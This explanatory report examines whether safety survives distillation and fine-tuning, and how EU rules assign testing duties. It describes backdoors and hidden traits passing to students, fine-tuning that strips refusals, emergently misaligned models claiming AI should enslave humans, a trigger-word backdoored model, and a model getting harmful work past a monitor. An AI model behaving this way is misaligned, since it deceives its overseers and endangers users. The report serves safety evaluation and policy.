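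That later student also did better than its original, Qwen3-8B, in one of Li and colleagues' tests. With the added text that imitates compliance, 9.0% of the student's responses were unsafe, compared with 16.1% of Qwen3-8B's. When the attacker instead wrote the first words of the response, the rates were about the same, at 37.3% for the student and 36.5% for Qwen3-8B.

People sometimes attribute a student model's safety results to its teacher. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) reported that "DeepSeek-R1" responded unsafely to 12% of 1,260 test prompts, compared with 1.2% for o3-mini. The model tested was the 70B version, a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the 12% figure applies to that student.

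### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait that its training data never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
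2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Nief and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the original model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves named them in up to 50.4% of its answers when given Qwen's default system prompt. That share reached 97.9% when the system prompt in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT.

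Filtering the data for suspicious content can't reliably prevent this. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same frequencies. In small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, even though no single list of numbers contained anything a filter could detect.

#### Does the student need the same starting model?

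Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires shared starting weights. On this account, a preference for wolves shifts the teacher's numbers in a way specific to its own network, so only a student with nearly the same network would link those numbers back to wolves. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this requirement, reporting no transfer between a Qwen and an OLMo model in either direction.

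Tang and colleagues found that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. The table covers students trained on finished lists of numbers. It shows how many runs produced a student that preferred the animal more than every comparison student did, and the typical rise in the animal's probability in those runs. Chance alone would rarely produce such a student in more than about 4% of runs.

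| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

When the student received feedback on its own text, even this partial protection disappeared. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and using the same model for teacher and student did not consistently help the transfer.

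F and S differ in size, so they can't have the same starting weights. If S learned only from F's finished answers, it would probably pick up little this way, but feedback from F could pass on more. The risk from finished answers is greatest when a developer trains an update on the previous version's outputs, since both often come from the same base model. Special-purpose versions and fine-tuned copies often share a base model too.

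These experiments mostly concern harmless preferences, and Tang and colleagues did most of theirs on models with only 160 million weights. Nief and colleagues also consider the effect fragile. When they removed Qwen's default system prompt, which the student had seen in training, the student's rate of naming wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when training could change every weight, but Tang and colleagues found it under that kind of training.

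The effect still matters for safety. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, passed to students this way. A developer that finds a fault in a teacher should therefore test the students directly under varied system prompts, even if their training data looks clean. Testing only for that fault may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

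### Passing safety on deliberately

Distillation can transfer safety if the developer designs the training for it. Shang and colleagues used a small teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, whose makers had built safety into its original training by rewriting harmful web pages and adding refusals. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same design. The researchers gave the student prompts from the teacher's safety data, then trained it on the teacher's feedback and on ordinary chat and safety examples.

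They then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals by accident. The table shows average attack success rates on four sets of harmful requests and average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Attacks before fine-tuning | Attacks after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
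| Student, teacher's finished answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, teacher's feedback | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

Before the fine-tuning, the two distilled students seemed equally safe. Afterwards, attacks succeeded three times as often on the student that had learned from finished answers as on the one that had learned with feedback. Testing only S could therefore miss a difference that is important to the bank that makes T. The student that had learned with feedback also kept its general ability, which was far higher than the teacher's.

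The benefit was smaller when the student came from a different model family from the teacher. For Llama-3-8B, attacks after fine-tuning succeeded 11.9% of the time with distillation and 16.7% without it. The token-matching method also mattered. With a cruder method, attacks on a 3B Llama student succeeded 23.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% after ordinary safety training.

The protection failed under deliberate misuse. When at least 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the distilled student was no safer than one with ordinary training, although the teacher remained much safer than both. Shang and colleagues used only one safety-trained teacher in these tests, so it isn't clear how well the method would work with others.

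The researchers also had some success in passing on a teacher's lack of dangerous knowledge. The teacher's makers had removed hazardous biology from its training data. After the distilled student was fine-tuned on mathematics, it scored 32.0% on a hazardous-biology test, almost the same as before. The score of a model that had unlearned the material in the usual way rose from 28.1% to 36.3%.

### Who can test a distilled model

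A developer that distils its own flagship has the best chance of making the student safe. It can give S feedback as well as answers, include harmful requests among the prompts, and rerun the attacks that worked on F before releasing S. It also knows which model S started from and what data S was trained on. Outsiders need this information to judge how far F's results apply to S.

The R1 students fit this description only partly. DeepSeek had full access to R1, but other companies had made the models it trained as students. Meta's safety tests of Llama don't cover DeepSeek's later training, so DeepSeek was best placed to test the result before release. Because it published the weights, others could test the students later, and Zhang and colleagues could retrain them.

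An outsider might instead collect F's answers without permission and train its own model on them. It would usually get only finished text, and it would probably choose prompts for the skill it wanted and throw away refusals. F's capability results wouldn't be a reliable upper limit on what this student can do, since the outsider's starting model might already know more than F about some dangerous subject.

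F's developer may not know that such a student exists, and it doesn't have the student's weights. If the outsider sells access, the developer can test the student as an ordinary customer. If the outsider publishes the weights, anyone can test the student fully. If the outsider keeps the student private, nobody else can test it.

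## What does fine-tuning do to safety, and who tests the fine-tuned copies?

The bank that makes T wants a help-desk model that talks about lost cards the way its staff do, not one with weaker refusals than S. But fine-tuning can weaken refusals whether or not anyone intends it, and the developer of S may never see T.

### Harmful examples and harmless ones

The best-known evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst rating before and after fine-tuning. The starting figures vary because the system prompts differed.

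| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none of them harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

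Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The last two rows, which show training on Alpaca and Dolly, are closer to the bank's situation. People use these public datasets to make models more helpful. They did much less damage, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave almost six times as many of the worst answers after training on Alpaca as before. The damage was greater for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other subjects, so a test that covers only a few subjects could miss most of it.

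Newer work shows the same weakness. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave safety training to three older chat models that had had little or none, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions from Alpaca. After the safety training, a version of Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 0.06% of 520 harmful prompts, or about one answer in 1,560 over three runs. After the harmless fine-tuning, the rate rose to 75.4%. Vicuna-7B went from 7.6% to 48.5%. Mistral started out far safer than Vicuna but ended up far less safe, so the earlier score was a poor guide to the later one, as with the distilled students. Commercial developers do much more safety training, and their models may stay safer after fine-tuning.

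### Why refusals are so easy to lose

Like distillation, fine-tuning doesn't reward the model for keeping refusals that the training data never require. This explains why refusals can fade, but not why they fade much faster than the model's general ability.

Zhang and colleagues think part of the reason is that models refuse in stock phrases. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, half of its replies began with the same few words. With harmless instructions, the most common opening accounted for only about 1% of replies. In a separate experiment, a model learned to give a fixed refusal about as quickly as a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The researchers conclude that a stock refusal is an "outlier", meaning that it has little connection to the rest of what the model has learned about language, which makes it easy to learn and easy to overwrite.

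They tested this by training three base models on different kinds of safe reply. Some learned stock refusals, some learned the ordinary replies of an existing chat model, and some learned "natural" replies that explain what is wrong with the specific request. All were then trained further on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after this further training.

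| Model | Stock refusals | Chat model's replies | Natural replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

The models trained on natural replies were the safest after the harmless training in all three cases, but it is less clear that they lost less of their safety. Qwen's rate of harmful answers rose by 30 points with natural replies and by 26 with stock refusals, so the natural-reply version ended safer only because it started safer. The size of the loss differed greatly only for Llama. Even the best of these models gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts after the harmless training, so stock phrases can't fully explain the loss of safety.

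Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a second account in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples disrupts a narrow pathway near the model's output that normally triggers a refusal when the model recognises a harmful request. Training on a few safety examples can restore the refusals, which suggests that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer acts on that recognition. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the weights, protects the pathway at first, but less so as fine-tuning increases.

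*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations. Safety training may affect mainly the first few words of a reply, or only a small share of the weights. Or the model may revert towards its original training, which used far more data than its safety training did. These explanations are compatible with each other and with the two above, since all of them describe refusal as a small addition to the much larger amount the model has learned.

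How much fine-tuning weakens safety also depends on the training data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on either human-written answers or the model's own answers to the same questions. Its own answers did far less damage, so the harm came mostly from the new content or style rather than from fine-tuning itself. The bank's transcripts are in the style of its employees rather than of S, so they may do more damage than their harmless subject suggests.

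If the model still recognises harm, the obvious remedy is to add refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues found that this helped but didn't fully restore safety. When they mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst rating fell from 31.8% to around 20%, which was still almost four times the rate before fine-tuning. The bank would have to test T even if it had added refusals.

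### Emergent misalignment

Testing a model with a list of harmful requests can reveal weakened refusals, but it can't reliably detect emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

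Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that it did not disclose. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. An unmodified GPT-4o judged about 20% of the coherent answers to be misaligned. For example, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans. It also gave dangerous advice and praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

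More capable models were more affected. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, lower in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini than in GPT-4o, and close to zero in the weaker recent models. So a bank that first fine-tuned a cheap model on its data and saw no problem would have little reason to assume that a more capable model was safe to train on the same data.

Three comparisons help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests or models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention implied by the training data. Writing insecure code on request is helpful, but secretly giving it to someone who didn't ask for it is malicious, and a model trained to do this may learn to be malicious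 in general.

The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer that reran only its refusal benchmark could find little wrong with them. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, which resembled the training data, the models gave misaligned answers more often, including some models that had seemed unaffected. In another experiment, a model misbehaved only when a trigger word appeared in the user's message.

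#### Later findings

Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. According to Betley and colleagues' review of this work, it appears in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and gets stronger with size except in Gemma. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave no misaligned answers before training on risky financial data, but 40.7% of its answers were misaligned afterward. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the rate fell to between 21% and 24%.

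The financial result might worry a bank whose old transcripts include bad advice, though a few bad transcripts probably wouldn't be enough to cause broad misalignment. One follow-up study mixed insecure code with harmless examples and found that at least 75% of the data had to be insecure before the effect appeared. Further training on a small number of good examples also reduced it considerably. Most of the studies used text written at least partly by another AI model. The one that used mistakes made by real people did find broad misalignment, but the model also gave many incoherent answers, which a bank would probably notice.

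Stopping the training early doesn't seem to solve the problem, because misalignment and skill at the task develop together, with no clear point at which to stop. A test before training might eventually help. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity in response to the test questions, measured before the narrow fine-tuning, partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is still a research result and can't yet replace testing the finished model.

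### Two copies made in the same way

Suppose the bank tests T thoroughly and is satisfied. A month later it fine-tunes S again, using the same software and nearly the same transcripts. Can it rely on the earlier test for the new copy?

Fraser and colleagues measured how much the scores of such copies vary. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and on Dolly, with 14,624 examples in each dataset. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. They saved a copy after each of the five passes through the data, which gave them 150 copies, including those from the runs on the model's own answers. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each copy fulfilled.

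In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, one copy fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference comes from randomness in how a model picks its words, since even a single copy got different scores when the researchers repeated the test. Fine-tuned copies generally varied more between repeated tests than the original models did.

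A rough calculation shows how large a margin is needed to certify one copy from another's test results. If scores follow a bell curve, a range of 9 points among five copies suggests a standard deviation of about 9 / 2.33, or 3.9 points. The difference between any two copies then has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.9, or about 5.5 points, and will exceed 11 points about one time in 20. A bank with a limit of, say, 20% harmful answers would therefore want the first copy to score below 9% before it accepted a second one untested. The 9-point range is the widest that Fraser and colleagues found, so most cases would need a smaller margin. But the bank will also have changed some of the transcripts, which adds variation that the calculation leaves out.

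These were small models with high rates of harmful answers, and the spread could be narrower for a large model that refuses nearly every harmful request. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without chat training. If the researchers used those versions, part of the rise after fine-tuning may come from the models learning to answer instructions. Even with these caveats, testing one copy once is not enough. Several runs of a few hundred prompts take little compute, and the bank could use them to check whether a change from last month is larger than the ordinary noise.

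Counting refusals also doesn't measure how bad the answers are. Fraser and colleagues found cases where one model "fulfilled" a request for insults with something quite mild, while another answered it with a stream of abuse. On requests for hate speech, fine-tuning made Mistral's answers more toxic on average and much more variable. Someone at the bank should therefore also read the worst answers.

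### The copies that nobody counts

No organisation tracks all the fine-tuned copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, but it gives no total for derivatives of all kinds and no figure for how many come with safety documentation. Even a full count of the models on Hugging Face would leave out T, because the bank has no reason to publish it.

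Download counts give some idea of how many fine-tuned copies there could be. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. Most downloads don't lead to a new model, but each one could be used to make one. The researchers list testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem, since the models differ in design and new ones appear constantly. Platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find the models that break their content rules.

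### What fine-tuning services check

A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can check both the customer's data and the finished copy. In 2023, checks on the data were weak. Qi and colleagues uploaded 100 openly harmful examples to OpenAI's service, and its moderation flagged none. A stricter filter was possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst rating. But no filter the researchers tried, including GPT-4, caught the ten examples of obedience, and filtering can't be expected to stop harmless data such as Alpaca.

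By June 2025, OpenAI was also testing models after customers fine-tuned them. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, the service's log showed that an evaluation against OpenAI's usage policies ran for about 13 minutes before the model became available. The fine-tuned copies fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original GPT-4o mini, the opposite of what happened with the open models. OpenAI evidently did something during or after training to preserve safety, but the log doesn't show what. OpenAI also monitored how customers used the fine-tuned models, and the researchers received a warning for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten questions in their benchmark.

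These checks have gaps. Some of the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini copies produced threats and sexual insults that the researchers never saw from the original model. Since the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are private, Betley and colleagues must have made their misaligned versions through OpenAI's service, which let them use the resulting models. An evaluation that mainly tests for compliance with forbidden requests would probably pass a model that still refuses most of them. A service could close part of this gap by adding a few open-ended questions to its evaluation, in the format of the customer's data.

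### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't test every version that others make from them, but it can make the most dangerous version it can think of and test that. OpenAI did this before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work.

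OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while its general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

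The extra training raised many of the biology scores substantially. The released model scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it did better than the human experts on those questions, but it still did worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on every internal biology test except one, where it scored one point higher. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's separate tests.

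The extra training made little difference in hacking. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and the specially trained version did slightly worse than o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI concluded that a skilled attacker couldn't raise gpt-oss-120b to the High level in either field.

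Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, commented on the method. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. The main remaining weakness is that a real attacker might have better data or tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that adding back the biology texts they had filtered out of the original training data might have raised the scores.

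#### The smaller model

OpenAI ran its ordinary tests of refusals, jailbreaks and factual errors on both gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. It did the worst-case training only on the 120b model, because that was the more capable of the two, and used a near-final snapshot of it.

The argument from lesser capability is fairly strong for biology, which depends heavily on knowledge. The 20b model answered 6.7% of short factual questions correctly, compared with 16.8% for the 120b model, and did worse on graduate-level science. The gap is smaller in skills closer to hacking. With tools, the 20b model came close to the larger one in competitive programming and slightly beat it on one mathematics competition. Since even the specially trained 120b model couldn't complete a network attack without hints, the 20b model was unlikely to become dangerous in 2025. But far more people can modify the 20b model,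 because it runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Repeating the hacking test on it would also have cost much less than the original test.

A similar exercise today would be less likely to produce such a reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. Less than a year later, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest closed model of that generation, High in both biology and cybersecurity.

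#### Has anyone repeated it?

Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release, though their August 2026 survey partly describes the situation in 2025. The closest later exercise is the release of GLM-5.3 by the Chinese developer Z.AI. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Access then widened, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

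Releasing a model in stages gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still fix them. The gpt-oss test involved fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards, but it's unclear from the description whether anyone did the same to GLM-5.3. The omission is more noticeable because the same framework calls worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release.

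### Should the modifier test, or the original developer?

The results above give the bank good reasons to test T, even if no law requires it to. Fine-tuning on harmless data, or even changing the random seed, can change a model's safety scores, so the bank can measure T's safety only by testing T. The bank also knows what T is for and can write test questions in the format its customers use. Qi and colleagues recommend this kind of audit after fine-tuning, and OpenAI warns that some companies will need to add their own safeguards to gpt-oss to match those in OpenAI's hosted products.

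But relying on modifiers alone would leave most of the risk unexamined. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers don't know fine-tuning can reduce safety, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also warns that such users can reduce it by accident. The bank can run a refusal benchmark, but it can't judge whether T could help someone make a biological weapon. People who remove safeguards on purpose have no interest in testing. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can publish a version without safeguards for ordinary users to download and run.

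A company that uses a model someone else has fine-tuned can't fully trust a simple audit. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a prompt contained three particular words. Its answers got the worst rating on 4.2% of harmful prompts without those words, not much more than the original model's 1.8%, but on 63.3% of harmful prompts with them.

The original developer can do something that no modifier can, which is to set a limit for all the derivatives at once. Let *c*<sub>max</sub>(*t*) be the success rate at a dangerous task *t* of the most capable version the developer can make by fine-tuning S. For any derivative *D* whose maker has no better methods, data or equipment,

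*c*<sub>D</sub>(*t*) ≤ *c*<sub>max</sub>(*t*).

If *c*<sub>max</sub> is well below the danger threshold, nobody has to find and test every copy for that danger. The developer has to establish this before it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues include this check in their release rule, under which a developer should publish weights without restrictions only if the risk is acceptable for both the original model and hostile modifications of it. They also want developers to test again after any important change to the data, training methods, tools or form of release.

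The limit isn't permanent, because better tools and training methods will appear while the old weights are still available, and a later attacker may have data that the developer lacked. It is also hard to be sure that the developer found the worst case because, as Casper and colleagues note, trying every kind of modification would take too much computing power. The limit also applies only to capability, so the bank can't use it to judge whether T flatters customers, misleads them about overdraft fees or has stopped refusing to write threats.

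The developer should therefore measure how dangerous anyone could make S, and the bank should measure how T behaves, since each can do its part reasonably well. If the bank fine-tunes through the developer's service, the developer can do both. If the bank downloads the weights instead, the developer can still help by publishing its test prompts, grading software and S's scores, so that the bank can run the same test on T and see what changed.

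## What do laws and company policies require for each version?

The EU's AI Act puts nearly all the duty to test a model on its original developer. A bank that fine-tunes the model normally takes on none of a developer's duties. The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

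Developers can comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its rules on testing are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. Meta had not signed by then. Developers that don't sign must comply with the Act in another way.

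The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What counts as one model?

When a developer assesses risk under the Code, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. The developer of F therefore can't test only the fully protected version and ignore the helpful-only one. In the Code's comparisons between models, however, "model" means a single version.

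The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also define a model broadly. Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the developer later does to it counts as part of the same model. A 4-bit copy that the developer itself makes is therefore not a new model, and the developer's duty to keep assessing the original also covers the copy.

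It is less clear how the guidelines treat S. They mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If S had its own pre-training run, it is probably a separate model, and it could then fall below the threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines estimate training compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. If S has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, *C* is about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or 7% of the threshold. The developer must add the computation F used to write private training data for S, but not the computation that went into training F. If F has 500 billion weights and wrote a trillion tokens, at about two operations per weight per token, that adds 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is still only about a sixth of the threshold.

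The systemic-risk duties might therefore not apply to S, even though they apply to the model it learned from. The Commission can still designate S as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

### The rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

If a smaller model does have systemic risk, its developer may be able to rely partly on the assessment of another model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. A reference model must meet three conditions:

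1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and given the AI Office its Model Report, which sets out the tests, risks and safeguards.
2. The developer knows enough about the model's design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

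The first condition lets older models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 serve as references even though they never went through the Code's process. This matters less over time, because few new models will score as low as they did. The condition could also affect the order of releases. Developers acting in good faith may delay a full Model Report by up to 15 business days if they provide an interim one. Read literally, the condition doesn't allow F to serve as a reference for S until the full report arrives.

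The smaller model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the smaller model to cause harm.
2. Its scores on lightweight benchmarks, both of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
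3. There are no known differences in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The developer applies these conditions separately to each risk. The Code always requires it to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. S might therefore count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

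#### Which duties are lifted?

| Duty | When a similarly safe model is exempt |
|---|---|
| Have qualified outside evaluators test the model as part of a full assessment | For each risk on which it is similarly safe |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which it is similarly safe |
| Update the Model Report at least every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | If it is similarly safe on every identified risk |
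| Publish a summary of the Model Report, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | If it is similarly safe |
| Publish a summary of the developer's safety framework, where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | If all the developer's models are similarly safe |

Campos illustrates the rule with a developer that releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. He says that if the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it will have very little specific work to do on them. The exemptions in the table don't go that far, because none of them excuses the developer from doing its own evaluations of Sonnet and Haiku. But the Code also doesn't require developers to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, which could reduce the work on Haiku to nearly what Campos describes.

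The developer must still explain in the Model Report how both sets of conditions are met. The AI Office receives this explanation, but the public may not, because the same rule removes the duty to publish a summary. Outsiders can check the comparison only if the developer chooses to publish the scores, as Anthropic does for many tests of its smaller models.

#### When the reference model loses its status

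If new evidence shows that F's risks may not be acceptable, F stops being a safe reference model. The developer then has six months either to find another reference for S or to complete everything it skipped, including any outside evaluation.

S could be out of date before the six-month deadline for finishing the missing tests, since Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos after only ten weeks. The developer must still act on known dangers before that deadline. It must update S's Model Report within a reasonable time if its case for S's safety has been seriously weakened, and it must restrict or withdraw S if necessary to keep the risk acceptable.

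### Does the rule ask for the right evidence?

The rule's capability requirement is stricter than an argument based on model size, because every relevant score, not just the average, must be no higher than the reference model's. The result still depends on which benchmarks the developer chooses.

The allowance for minor increases could also let them accumulate. The conditions do not expressly stop a developer from using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next. Five successive increases of 2% would add up to about 10%, and outside evaluators would not have tested any of the five models. The developer would have to argue each time that the increase was immaterial, and the AI Office could reasonably ask for a comparison with the first model in the chain.

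The bigger weakness is that the developer has to measure capability, but for behaviour it is enough that no relevant difference is *known*. A larger model's results are a poorer guide to a smaller model's behaviour than to its capability. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, for example, far more of the severe biology attacks worked on GPT-6 Luna than on GPT-6 Astra. The rule can give a developer a reason not to run such a test, because a developer that knew about the difference would have to explain why it didn't materially raise the risk.

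Defenders of the rule have a good reply, which rests on three other parts of the Code:

- **Proportionality.** The amount of scrutiny should match the risk. If S can't give useful help with a biological weapon, a higher rate of compliance with requests for one matters much less.
- **The safety margin.** The developer must allow for missing information and measurement error when it compares the models. A small model that only just qualifies on paper should therefore fail.
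- **Risk identification.** The developer must identify risks before it makes the comparison, and the Code's list of things to consider includes a tendency to deceive, misalignment with human intentions and safeguards that are easy to remove. A developer that skipped this step couldn't claim that it had foreseen no new way for S to cause harm.

The rule doesn't remove the developer's own evaluations. These must also cover behaviour where it is relevant to the risk and include some open-ended testing, so a developer that follows the whole Code in good faith will discover many of the important differences.

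But the reply only partly answers the objection. A safety margin is easy to apply to a benchmark score, but it is hard to know how wide the margin should be for a jailbreak rate that nobody has measured. Proportionality also helps less when S is nearly as capable as F. The Commission could solve most of this problem by requiring lightweight behaviour tests alongside the lightweight capability tests. Developers already run such tests on many small models, so this would add little work.

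### Applying the rule to Claude 5.5

Anthropic's 5.5 models are a real case similar to Campos's example, except that Anthropic released them on different dates. If Opus 5.5 qualified as the reference model and Anthropic wanted to treat Haiku 5.5 as similarly safe, the public evidence would support that claim better for some risks than for others. This example does not assume that Anthropic has actually used the rule.

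| Risk | Evidence on Haiku 5.5 | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Well below Opus 5.5 by Anthropic's estimate, but beat the older Opus 5 on part of an RNA test | Probably, if it doesn't beat Opus 5.5 on that part by a material amount |
| Cyberattacks | Far worse than Opus 5.5 at hacking; somewhat lighter safeguards | Very likely |
| Loss of control | Much less successful than Opus 5.5 at getting harmful work past a monitor; easier to hijack through prompt injection | Probably |
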